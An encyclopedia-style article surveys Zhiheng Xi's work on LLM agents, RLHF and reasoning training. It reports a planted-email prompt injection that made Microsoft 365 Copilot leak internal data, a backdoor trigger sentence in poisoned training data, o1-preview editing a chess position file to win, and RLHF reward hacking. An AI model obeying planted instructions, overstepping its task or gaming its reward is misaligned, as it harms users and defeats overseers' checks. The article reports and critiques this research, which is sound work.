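# Zhiheng Xi's research on language-model agents, reinforcement learning and agent safety

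## Zhiheng Xi and his 2023 survey of AI agents and their risks

Zhiheng Xi, a natural language processing researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, is best known as the first-listed author of a 2023 survey of AI agents. He has a bachelor's degree from Nanjing University and interned at Microsoft Azure in 2021. Underline's *Zhiheng Xi*, an undated speaker page on a site for conference talks, describes him as a second-year master's student in the Fudan NLP Group, advised by Tao Gui, Qi Zhang and Xuanjing Huang, who heads the group. The page is out of date, since he was in the first year of the degree in August 2023. He was still publishing with all three advisers in 2026, as the fourth of sixteen authors of *RLPgR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in a volume of the conference EMNLP. The listing for that paper doesn't give his academic rank.

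A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Fine-tuning is further training, for example to make the model follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the outputs that received more reward more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its observations, reasoning and actions in order.

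An LLM-based agent is a system in which a language model observes an environment, decides what to do, and acts through text, tools or a physical body. For an agent buying a train ticket, the trajectory includes the request, the timetable pages and the purchase, and the reward might be 1 for the right ticket and 0 for anything else.

### The survey and its model of an agent

In *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) surveyed agents built on large language models when such systems were very new. They argue that earlier AI agents were good at single tasks, such as Go, but that the field lacked a general model from which to build agents for many tasks. They think the language model can be that general model. Ten of the survey's 29 authors are marked as equal contributors, including Xi, who is also one of three corresponding authors. It would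 be a mistake to quote the group's opinions as his.

The survey found many readers. An undated copy of Xi's profile on the code-hosting site GitHub shows about 6,800 stars, a kind of public bookmark, for the survey's accompanying list of papers. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) at Renmin University in Beijing, had covered much of the same material a few weeks earlier. The journal *Science China Information Sciences* published a version of the Fudan survey in 2025.

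Xi and colleagues divide an agent into perception, brain and action. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Chengdu for two nights in May, within a budget. The perception module turns the request, and later the pages of hotel sites, into a form the language model can process. The brain, which is mostly the language model, draws on stored knowledge and on memory (the user wanted a quiet room last time), then reasons and makes a plan. The action module carries out the plan by calling tools such as a calendar, a search engine and a payment form. The results go back through perception, so the brain can change the plan if the hotel is full. In their own example, someone asks whether it will rain, and the agent checks the forecast and hands over an umbrella.

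The division into perception, brain and action is loose, and Xi and his coauthors say that not every study will use every part. It is useful for studying risk because it shows where problems can arise. The perception module may receive hostile text, the brain may make mistakes, and the action module can spend real money.

They also decline to take a position on whether such a system is an agent in the philosophical sense, with desires and intentions of its own. Some researchers they cite think that a model which merely predicts the next word cannot have intentions, while others have experimental evidence that models form partial representations of the beliefs and desires of whoever wrote the text. The group instead defines an AI agent by what it does, which is to perceive, decide and act. That is a sensible choice for a survey of engineering, but it causes some difficulty later, when the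 survey discusses agents that might want power.

### Four tests of an agent

Xi and colleagues propose judging how good an agent is by its utility, sociability, values and ability to evolve continually.

Utility is mostly how often the agent completes its task, such as booking a trip. Xi's group also includes efficiency, since an agent that is too slow or too expensive to run is of little use. Sociability covers how well the agent understands and produces language, including irony and implied meaning, how well it cooperates or negotiates with others, and whether it can stay in an assigned role. To test values, evaluators check whether the agent is honest, including about tasks it can't do, whether it is harmless, and whether it fits the culture and context in which it works. The methods the group lists are purpose-built benchmarks, deliberate attempts to bypass the model's restraints ("jailbreaks"),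 scores from human annotators, and ratings from other agents.

The fourth test, whether an agent can evolve, is the least settled. Such an agent should learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, set its own goals in an open world, and carry its skills into unfamiliar surroundings. Xi and his co-authors see it as a benefit that this agent would need much less human intervention. A few pages later they warn that people may lose the ability to predict or control agents, but they do not connect the two points. Choosing its own goals and needing little supervision make an agent both more useful and harder to govern, and it would help to know how much usefulness the group would give up to keep agents governable.

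### Attacks, errors and misuse

The survey's discussion of risks begins with adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand inputs altered to fool it. Given an ordinary input x, the system returns an output y. An attacker adds a disturbance δ and submits x′ = x + δ. A robust system still returns y, while a fragile one returns a different output, y′. In a photograph, δ may be a change in pixel values too slight for a person to see. In text, δ might be a misspelling or a swapped synonym, and the plus sign represents an edit rather than literal addition.

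Xi and colleagues argue that attacks matter more for agents because an attack on a language model produces bad text, while the same attack on an agent can lead to destructive actions. For example, if a chatbot is fooled into recommending the wrong hotel, a person can still reject the recommendation, but a fooled agent may have already paid for the room. They add that an attack may arrive as an image or a sound, and that someone could tamper with an agent's instructions for using a tool.

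This part of the survey is the closest to Xi's own work. It cites three items he helped write, one of which seems to be the closest he has come to a personal statement on safety. He does not appear to have published one alone. *Safety and Ethical Concerns of Large Language Models* (Xi, Zheng and Gui, 2023) outlined a 90-minute tutorial for a Chinese computational linguistics conference that August. It discusses bias, robustness and poisoning as ways a model comes to produce harmful text, and does not cover agents.

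The tutorial is more concrete than the survey about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. It recounts a 2017 experiment in which Koh and Liang flipped a model's answer in more than 77% of the targeted test cases by changing only two training examples, and in nearly all of them by changing ten. Other researchers planted a harmless-looking sentence, "I watched this 3D movie", in film reviews as a trigger, and the model behaved normally until that sentence appeared. One defence relies on the tendency of such triggers to read oddly, which means that removing one makes the text measurably more predictable.

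The survey's remedies for attacks are adversarial training (training the model on attacked inputs), adding such inputs to the data, detectors for suspicious inputs, and a human who watches the agent and corrects it. The first three have published algorithms, but the group takes them from work on classifiers and language models and offers no design for an agent. It concedes that protecting every module at once without making the agent less useful is a harder problem. In their tutorial, Xi, Zheng and Gui note that adversarial training computes each attack in several steps and needs more computation as the model grows. In a 2022 first-author paper, whose code is on his GitHub profile, Xi tried to reduce this computation by finding a sparse part of the network that is robust. Xi, Zheng and Gui warn that methods of this kind may trade accuracy for robustness.

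The survey's next section, on trustworthiness, covers three faults that can arise without an attacker. The first is poor calibration. A well-calibrated model that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time, but language models often fail to express their certainty this accurately. The second is bias picked up from training data, which an agent may amplify by acting on it. The third is hallucination, the production of text that departs from the facts. Xi and colleagues suggest two specific remedies, connecting the model to an outside database and using process supervision, which gives feedback on the individual steps of a solution as well as the result. They also cite "debiasing methods" and "calibration techniques" without explaining them. Finally, they suggest having the model show its reasoning to make its predictions more credible. This is a weaker remedy than it sounds, because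 a plausible explanation raises a reader's confidence whether or not it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

The survey lists the expected forms of misuse: manipulation of public opinion, false information, attacks on computer systems, fraud and even terrorism. Xi's group calls for strict regulation before deployment and better security design from companies, but does not say what either would contain. Their one proposal that a developer could carry out is to train agents to recognise threatening intent and refuse. This helps when the request itself is dangerous, but much less when a malicious user splits the job into tasks that each look innocent.

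Xi and his coauthors illustrate the risk of unemployment with John Galsworthy's story *Quality*, in which a fine shoemaker loses his trade to machine production and starves. They fear something similar for people whose work consists of filling in forms, polishing text or writing code. They propose education and a safety net during the transition, but do not elaborate on either.

### Loss of control

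The survey covers its gravest risk, the loss of human control over agents, in one paragraph. Xi and colleagues write that as agents improve, even their developers may find it hard to understand, predict or reliably control them. If agents then surpass human intelligence and "develop ambitions", they might try to seize control of the world, with irreversible results. Xi and colleagues compare this scenario to Skynet, the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films, and hope that agents will follow something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them.

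Xi and his co-authors deserve credit for including this risk in a survey written mainly for engineers who build these systems, but their argument for it is thin. They do not explain how an agent would develop an ambition, and they are badly placed to do so because they set aside the question of whether agents have desires. They also do not consider the more mundane possibility that an agent with no ambition of its own might resist interference because it would prevent the agent from achieving a goal a user gave it.

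Xi and his co-authors recommend that researchers thoroughly understand how powerful agents work "before their development", anticipate their effects, and devise ways to regulate their behaviour. For the first recommendation they cite a study of the internal mathematics of transformers, the type of network behind language models, so they evidently have in mind what is now called interpretability research. This is a research direction, but they don't specify how much understanding would be enough or who should stop if it is lacking. The demand is also odd if taken literally, since much of what there is to understand about a network doesn't exist until someone trains it.

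### Simulated societies

The survey separately discusses simulated societies, in which researchers put many agents with different characters into a shared world and watch what happens. People can take part too. Xi and colleagues are enthusiastic about the method and hope it will help researchers study epidemics, economic policy and moral dilemmas, but they also give four warnings.

The broadest risk in the survey is unexpected social harm. Discrimination, bullying or even slavery might emerge among the agents, and malicious people might run experiments that no ethics board would allow. Small design errors could lead to anything from discomfort to physical injury. It is unclear how a simulation would cause an injury, and the proposed remedy, "rigorous ethical guidelines and oversight", is given without details.

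Xi and his co-authors warn more sharply about stereotypes. Minority groups appear rarely in training text, so models portray them poorly, and a simulated member of such a group tends to follow prevailing stereotypes. A social scientist who studies the simulation may then mistake those stereotypes for findings. Xi and his co-authors suggest more varied training data and adjustments to the models, but admit that much work remains.

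The survey's most practical remedies are those for privacy risks, since developers could start on all of them immediately. Users may reveal personal details that the agent keeps in memory, and someone may later steal or misuse them. Xi and his colleagues recommend regularly deleting stored data, obtaining user consent, and using differential privacy, which adds noise so that published results reveal very little about any one person.

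The survey's last warning is about over-reliance. Some users of "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, grew attached to it and started a petition to free it when Microsoft toned down its personality. The survey proposes telling users that agents do not replace human relationships and teaching them healthy boundaries. But it also notes that these users already know they are talking to a program, so telling them again would probably do little.

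Xi and his co-authors also discuss larger societies of hundreds or thousands of agents. They describe agents that recruit other agents to share their workload, and present this as flexibility. The difficulties they list are computing cost, coordination, and errors that spread as agents pass messages along. They do not list the problem of human oversight when agents can increase their own numbers. Later surveys have given such systems more attention. For example, *Large Model Based Agents* (2025) treats security and privacy among multiple agents as a main topic, and covers how attacks work and how to counter them.

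### Hidden instructions and unprompted workarounds

Two developments in 2025 are a fair test of how well the 2023 account holds up. The first involves prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the model follows them. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a firm's email and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email as background, follow the instructions and send internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that no customers had been affected.

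Xi and colleagues were broadly right to expect that hostile input would come through the perception module and do more damage in a system that can act. But they wrote little about the attack itself. One sentence mentions maliciously modified instructions for using tools. Prompt injection appears only in the references, where they cite a 2023 study of it as part of their evidence that attacks can make models produce toxic text, which is the form the problem takes in chatbots rather than in agents.

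The formula x′ = x + δ also fits the case awkwardly. The planted email could be called δ, since a robust assistant would answer as if it were absent, but the classic δ is a disturbance that should not affect the meaning, and the planted email means what it appears to mean. The assistant has to work out whose instructions count. Training on misspelled or reworded inputs does not teach that, and a detector that looks for strange text may miss a politely worded email.

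The second development is agents that get around obstacles without anyone suggesting it. In February 2025, Palisade Research reported an experiment in which it gave language models access to a computer's command line and told them to win a game against a strong chess engine. In some runs, OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that held the position to give itself a winning one. This broke no rule, since the researchers had asked for a win and had not forbidden the edit. The difficulty is that no user can list in advance everything an agent must leave alone.

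The survey comes closest to this in a remark that agents' abilities must stay within a harmless scope, to prevent unintended damage to their surroundings. Its test of values asks whether an agent refuses dangerous requests, and its passage on loss of control concerns machines more intelligent than people. Neither covers a model of ordinary ability given a harmless request. The group's primary measure of utility is the success rate, which would count an agent that wins by editing the board as successful.

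## How the "Secrets of RLHF" reports train a model on human preferences

Xi is a middle author on both "Secrets of RLHF" reports, which come from his group at Fudan. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) lists him thirteenth of 27 authors; Rui Zheng, Shihan Dou and Songyang Gao led the work. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists him fifteenth of 27; Binghai Wang, Rui Zheng, Lu Chen and Yan Liu led it. Neither report describes who did what, and the project's home page, *MOSS* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues), lists Xi under "Other authors". His share of the work is therefore unknown, though it was probably smaller than in the survey.

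The survey calls for honest and harmless agents, and the two reports study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model towards such qualities. People can often say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. In RLHF, developers collect many such comparisons, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and use its scores as the reward. The method works only as well as those scores track what people want, and much of both reports is about what happens when they don't.

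### From comparisons to a score

Zheng and colleagues used Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a version of it trained further on Chinese text. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using a million instruction examples for the Chinese model. This stage proved necessary, because when they applied reinforcement learning to a model that had skipped it, the model's command of language deteriorated badly.

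To build the reward model, they took a copy of the language model and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For English they used 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people had judged pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. For Chinese they hired annotators, who labelled 39,000 pairs. The main part of the training loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

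where x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer people preferred, y⁻ the one they rejected, and r the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), called the sigmoid, turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, the loss depends only on differences, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

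Zheng and colleagues then examined the test pairs on which the reward model and the human annotators disagreed most. One Chinese prompt asked who the gymnast Zou Kai is, and the reward model scored a long answer with invented facts much higher than a short, correct one. An English prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, and the reward model scored an answer that confidently described a porridge higher than one that asked for more information. These errors matter for honesty because a model trained on such scores learns to invent an answer when it doesn't know one.

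Accuracy was also a poor measure of whether a reward model was ready for use. It improved only slowly after 200 training steps, but reinforcement learning with the 200-step model gave unsatisfactory results.

### The penalty and the update

In the last stage the policy writes answers to prompts and the reward model scores them. The group subtracts a penalty from the score:

total reward = r(x, y) − η · KL(π_RL, π_SFT)

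The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. Here it compares the policy, π_RL, with the fine-tuned model it started from, π_SFT. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by η. With η = 0.05, an answer that scores 2 but has a divergence of 10 gets a reward of 1.5. The penalty preserves some variety in the answers and keeps them similar to those in the reward model's training data, which the reward model scores most reliably.

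A score for a whole answer does not show which words contributed to it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm the group studied, therefore uses another network, the value model or critic, to estimate at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is roughly how much this estimate rises after the policy chooses that token. If the estimate rises from 1.0 to 1.4, the advantage is about 0.4. In practice, PPO blends this one-step comparison with longer ones, because the short comparison relies on a value model that may be wrong and the longer ones include a lot of random variation.

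PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in small steps. Let ρ be the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with an advantage of 1 goes from a probability of 10% to 15%. The ratio is 1.5, but the formula counts it as 1.2, so there is nothing to gain from raising the probability further in that update. If the advantage were −1 instead, the minimum would be −1.5, and the update would still push the probability back down.

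The procedure keeps four large models in memory: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the value model. It also has many settings that can go wrong, and Zheng and colleagues set out to solve this practical problem.

### Pattern collapse and PPO-max

When the group ran ordinary PPO, the reward kept rising and the training loss settled as it should. But human judges and GPT-4 did not rate the answers any better. The policy was repeating patterns that the reward model scored highly. The group calls this pattern collapse, which is a case of what other researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation.

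The reward can't reveal the problem, since it is the quantity being gamed. Zheng and colleagues recommend watching for three other changes. Answers get longer, their perplexity falls (the text becomes more predictable under the policy), and the KL divergence from the starting model grows. All three take little compute to measure during training and need no human judge. They are only warning signs, however. An answer can be longer because it is more complete, and every PPO variant the group tried changed length and perplexity in a similar way early on, which they suspected was due to a bias in the reward model.

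The group then tested the many small adjustments that programmers make to PPO and combined the useful ones under the name PPO-max.

| What PPO-max does | Reason |
|---|---|
| Puts rewards on a common scale and cuts off extreme values | Abnormally high scores can't dominate an update |
| Applies the KL penalty at every token | It kept long training runs stable |
| Starts the value model from the reward model and trains it before the policy changes | Early advantage estimates are better |
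| Keeps only a small store of past answers | Old answers say little about the current policy |
| Limits the size of each gradient step | Noisy data does less damage, though the tests showed little difference |
| Mixes in ordinary pre-training text | The model loses less of its general language ability |
| Clips the value model's loss | The value model changes less abruptly |

The KL penalty mattered most for stable training. The AI company Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 in earlier work and seen no significant effect, while the Fudan group used 0.05 and found the penalty critical. Changing ε in the PPO formula had little effect and did not give the same stability. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choices, could also stabilise training, but a 10% change in one of its thresholds could make a run fail. With PPO-max, training remained stable for 10,000 steps.

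On prompts that tested harmlessness, human annotators preferred the English RLHF model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5% of the time. On helpfulness, they preferred the RLHF model 44% of the time and the SFT model 30%. The group also used GPT-4 to compare its models with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, but only on harmlessness. The English model lost 45% of these comparisons before RLHF and 24% after, while the Chinese model lost 37% before and 29% after.

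The report's results are now dated, and they were less impressive than its introduction suggests. There, the group claims performance comparable to ChatGPT for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Later in the report, it writes that its models still lag behind ChatGPT and that it has yet to study the effect of model size, and it gives no separate results for the larger model. The advice on method has aged better than the results. *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), the project's code repository, lists a best-paper award for the report at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

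### Ten reward models vote on the labels

If the reward model is the weak point, researchers can constrain the policy, as PPO-max does, or improve the reward model. The second report tries to improve the reward model, starting with the data. Wang and colleagues cite agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. With agreement this low, many labels in a preference dataset must be doubtful.

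To find pairs that may be mislabeled, the group trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, each in a different random order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the difference over the ten models. This average, which they call the preference strength, was negative for about 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though all ten had trained on the opposite label.

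The group compared these strengths with labels from GPT-4, using held-out pairs in batches of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the strongest pairs, on 54.4% of the pairs with a strength near zero, and on only 16.4% of the weakest. Three of their examples show what such numbers mean when they go through the sigmoid:

| Prompt | Mean strength | Probability given to the human label | Loss |
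|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | −5.86 | 0.3% | 5.86 |
| Setting up an outdoor running routine | 0.0027 | 50.07% | 0.69 |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

In the example about running, both answers only ask the user what kind of running or programme they want, so there is little reason to prefer one over the other. In the third example, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one supplies an address. Wrong labels do so much harm because training adjusts the model most where the loss is large, so the pair whose label is probably wrong has the most influence.

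To confirm this, Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by strength, split them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, models trained on the weakest fifth of the data did worse than random guessing, those trained on the next fifth did about as well as guessing, and the rest did better. The strongest tenth did not produce the best model, apparently because its pairs differ in obvious ways that a model can pick up without learning much else.

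The simplest remedy is label flipping, which swaps "chosen" and "rejected" for the pairs with the lowest strength. Models trained on the flipped pairs improved markedly. Label smoothing is more cautious. It replaces a label of 1 with 1 − α, for instance 0.9, and the loss becomes

−(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

where p is the probability the reward model gives to the human choice. With α = 0.1 the loss is lowest at p = 0.9, which corresponds to a score difference of about 2.2. Beyond that, pushing the scores further apart makes the loss worse. A wrong label does less damage, and the model is also less inclined to settle for the obvious features of the strongest pairs.

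The third remedy is an adaptive margin, which requires a larger score difference for pairs with a higher preference strength. The report's formula puts the margin outside the sigmoid, as log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − μ̂, where μ̂ is the strength already computed from the ten models. A constant added there has no gradient, so it could not affect training. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results do change when the group adds the margin. The developers of Llama 2, whose work the group cites for the idea, subtract the margin inside the sigmoid, where it does affect training. With a margin of 3, the loss still pushes a pair's scores apart when they already differ by 3, while the ordinary loss has nearly stopped doing so. *APLOT* (2025) develops the idea further, with margins that depend on how similar two answers are in meaning and on the scores the model currently predicts.

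The group tested the margin alone, flipping alone, and the margin with either flipping or smoothing. The ordinary reward model and the one with only a margin did best on the original validation labels, but their accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell. Their accuracy also fluctuated on validation sets that GPT-4 had relabelled or filtered. The three models that corrected labels were steadier. The group then ran PPO without a KL penalty. The policy drifted from its starting point at a constant rate with the three corrected reward models, but the drift accelerated and became erratic with the other two. The penalty, which was indispensable in the first report, therefore seems to have partly compensated for bad labels. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful prompts but only slightly better on requests for help.

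Voting can expose a label that conflicts with the rest of the data, but not a mistake most annotators share, because all ten models learned from the same comparisons in different orders. If most annotators liked confident, made-up answers, all ten models would learn to score such answers highly. A careful annotator's choice of an honest answer would then look like a mistake, and flipping it would remove a correct label. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) credit earlier work on groups of reward models with reducing reward hacking, but argue that such methods do not directly address a model's reliance on irrelevant features such as length. GPT-4's labels are only a partial outside check, because GPT-4 also relabelled the validation data and judged most of the final answers. However, it agreed with human judges of those answers 91% of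 the time, almost as often as the humans agreed with each other (93%).

An unusual label may not be a mistake. Liu and colleagues stress that annotators differ in their values as well as in how carefully they label, and that a single reward model for all of them can be biased. When an unusual label reflects a minority's honest preference, flipping it treats that preference as noise.

### Keeping up with a changing policy

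A reward model learns from an older model's answers, even when its labels are clean. As training changes the policy, the policy's answers look less and less like those in the comparisons, and the scores of different answers move closer together. The second half of the report describes two attempts to fix this.

The first is contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar inputs close together in its internal representation and different inputs far apart. In the version that worked best, called SimCSE, the same text goes through the reward model twice with random parts of the network switched off. Training pulls the two representations together and pushes them away from those of other texts. Wang and colleagues found that this made chosen and rejected answers overlap less and PPO more stable, but the final answers were only slightly better.

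The second remedy, MetaRM, uses fresh answers from the current policy without asking anyone to label them. Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. The reward model scores several new answers to the same prompt.
2. A trial update changes its parameters so that those scores spread further apart.
3. The usual loss on the old human comparisons is computed with the trial parameters.
4. The gradient of that loss updates the original parameters.

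This gives more weight to old comparisons that also help to separate the new answers. Step 2 rewards any difference between two scores, whichever answer scores higher, so it can separate answers without ranking them correctly. Only the old comparisons indicate which answer should score higher.

The group alternated this with PPO for several rounds. Human judges preferred the new policy to the SFT model on harmlessness in 48% of cases after the first round and 72% after the third, while its losses fell from 20% to 6%. Its win rate fell to 68% in the fourth round. The policy from the best round won 58% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18%. The decline also began in the fourth round for helpfulness, and in the fifth for summaries of online posts. MetaRM had delayed the problem from the first report but had not removed it. In the fourth round of the dialogue experiment, the reward continued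 to rise while the policy got no better, and the group concluded that the reward might no longer be reliable.

The prompts can become outdated as well. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024, with Xi as eighth of thirteen authors) trains one model to write varied prompts that draw unsafe answers from a second model, while training the second to resist them. On a set of attack prompts from Anthropic, 10.9% of attacks succeeded after ordinary RLHF and 4.5% after the two-player training.

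### Checkable rewards and the case for a value model

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes RLHF as still the dominant approach to alignment, but PPO now has rivals. Direct Preference Optimization trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is correct and does not favour long answers. Xi's own work on reasoning, which used PPO, also relies on final answers.

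Many developers have dropped the value model too. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy answers the same prompt several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. GRPO saves the memory and computation that a value model needs, but it does not estimate which tokens mattered, and an error in the reward directly affects the update.

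In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) argue that a strong value model is worth the extra resources when rewards are noisy. Xi is one of three equal first authors, so he had a larger part in this paper than in the "Secrets" reports. *VRPO* changes the value model in two ways. First, it adds an information bottleneck, which makes the model compress the text before predicting the reward and penalises it during training for retaining detail that doesn't help the prediction. Second, it adds a training signal from the output layer of a frozen language model at the most uncertain tokens. This signal is meant to keep the value model's attention on words that carry meaning.

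In a test with noisy rewards, a model answered each mathematics or science question five times, and the majority answer was treated as correct, though it was often wrong. A weaker 7-billion-parameter model averaged 22.4% on seven benchmarks before this training. GRPO reduced its score to 14.4% and PPO to 20.6%, while VRPO raised it to 25.1%. Dr.GRPO, a revised form of GRPO that also has no value model, raised it to 23.7%. VRPO's lead over Dr.GRPO comes entirely from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, and the two methods have practically the same average on the other six benchmarks. With a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, VRPO beat Dr.GRPO on all seven, averaging 38.1% to Dr.GRPO's 36.6%. These results are good evidence that VRPO is better than plain GRPO under noise, but weaker evidence that it needs a value model to achieve this.

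The group also trained a customer-service assistant with a learned reward model. Under PPO and GRPO, the answers grew longer and performance collapsed, much as the 2023 report described, while VRPO's answers stayed about the same length. It isn't obvious why a better value model should prevent this. Averaging can remove random errors, but not a consistent preference for length in the rewards the value model learns from. Perhaps the bottleneck makes the value model slower to learn that preference. Zhu and colleagues write that their method does not solve all forms of reward noise.

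## Training models to reason: clearer problems, reverse curricula and critics

Xi played a larger part in his group's work on reasoning than in the "Secrets of RLHF" reports. Four papers from 2023 to 2025 list him first among two to four equal first authors, and a fifth, from 2026, lists him third of three. The papers mostly concern mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Xi's earliest method changes the question, the next changes where the model starts practising, and the later ones add feedback on its answers.

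### Rewriting the question

In *Self-Polish*, Xi, Jin and colleagues (2023) improved a model's answers without training it. The model answers a problem, rewrites the problem more clearly and answers the new version. If the two answers agree, it stops. Otherwise it rewrites the problem once more and returns its answer to that version. The prompt contains examples of good rewrites, which leave out irrelevant details, group related facts or merge several facts into one.

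In one run, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was asked for Grover's profit if he buys three boxes of 20 face masks for $15 in total and sells the masks for $0.50 each. The problem also mentioned that his neighbour earned $10 last year. The model counted the three boxes as three masks, subtracted the neighbour's salary and answered −$8.50. Its first rewrite of the problem left out the neighbour, and the answer became $15. Its second put the number of masks per box next to the number of boxes, the answer was again $15, and the loop stopped. The neighbour's salary resembles the disturbance δ in the survey's account of robustness, since it should not affect the answer.

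Self-Polish's results are now mainly of historical interest. It raised the same model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 42.5% when the prompt asked only for an answer. When the prompt already made the model reason step by step, the best variant raised the average only from 62.6% to 64.0%, and every variant slightly lowered the score on MultiArith, an easy benchmark. The stopping rule is also weak because a model can make the same mistake twice.

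### Practising from the end of a solution

Suppose a model works through a problem in ten steps and makes a mistake in the eighth. Outcome supervision rewards only a correct final result, so the attempt gets no reward, the same as a nonsensical answer. That doesn't show where the mistake was, and on a hard problem the model may never get a reward. Process supervision solves both problems by scoring each step, but skilled annotators have to label steps to train the scoring model, which can still be wrong.

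*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents R3, a method meant to get much of the benefit of process supervision from a reward for the final answer. R3 gives the model most of a correct solution and has it practise completing the rest.

If a problem has four independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, one attempt in 16 earns a reward when the model starts from the beginning. If the model starts with the first three steps already solved, one attempt in two earns a reward, and any failure must come from the fourth step. Once the model has mastered that step, the starting point moves back one step. The last column below assumes that practice has raised the model's success rate on each later step to 90%.

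| Steps given | Steps left | Success without practice | Success after practising the later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 3 | 12.5% | 40.5% |
| 0 | 4 | 6.25% | 36.45% |

Rewards remain frequent throughout training. A model that gets each of n steps right with probability p succeeds with probability pⁿ when starting from the beginning, and this shrinks exponentially as n grows. Working backwards replaces that one search with n searches that each succeed with probability roughly p. Xi and his co-authors brought this idea to language models from robotics and computer games.

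Xi and colleagues chose five or six starting points in each demonstration, either at line breaks or at equal intervals. The policy received the question and the solution up to one of these points, then wrote the rest. A correct answer got a reward of 1. In mathematics, a wrong but numeric answer got 0.1 or 0.2. PPO then updated the policy, with the usual KL penalty.

They first trained in stages, from the easiest starting points to the hardest. Performance dropped sharply at each change of stage, apparently because the model had adapted too closely to the easy cases. The final version mixes all the starting points from the outset, so the "curriculum" in the title no longer has an order. The easy starts still supply early rewards, and what the model learns from them makes the harder starts more likely to succeed. (Xi returned to a staged schedule with ScalingInter-RL, a later method for agents.)

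The main tests used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on eight datasets covering mathematics, logic, reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another. One of the datasets, GSM8K, consists of grade-school math word problems.

| Method | GSM8K | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 15.1% | 35.4% |
| SFT | 41.6% | 60.2% |
| SFT, then ordinary RL | 44.7% | 61.5% |
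| SFT, then staged R3 | 47.7% | 62.8% |
| SFT, then mixed R3 | 50.5% | 65.6% |

When the models solved GSM8K problems by writing Python programs, R3 beat ordinary RL by an average of 4.2 points across three base models.

The gain on GSM8K depends heavily on the settings. Without the small reward for a wrong number, R3 scores 44.6%, level with ordinary RL, although the group writes in the paper that it still does better. Doubling the KL penalty reduces the score to 44.1%. For mathematics, the group also reported the best result from 50 passes through the training data, so small differences between methods aren't very reliable. In another test, removing the hardest starting points cut the GSM8K score to 44.7%, while removing the easiest cut it only to 48.9%. Practising the last steps evidently can't replace practising nearly the whole problem, which helps to explain why R3 works.

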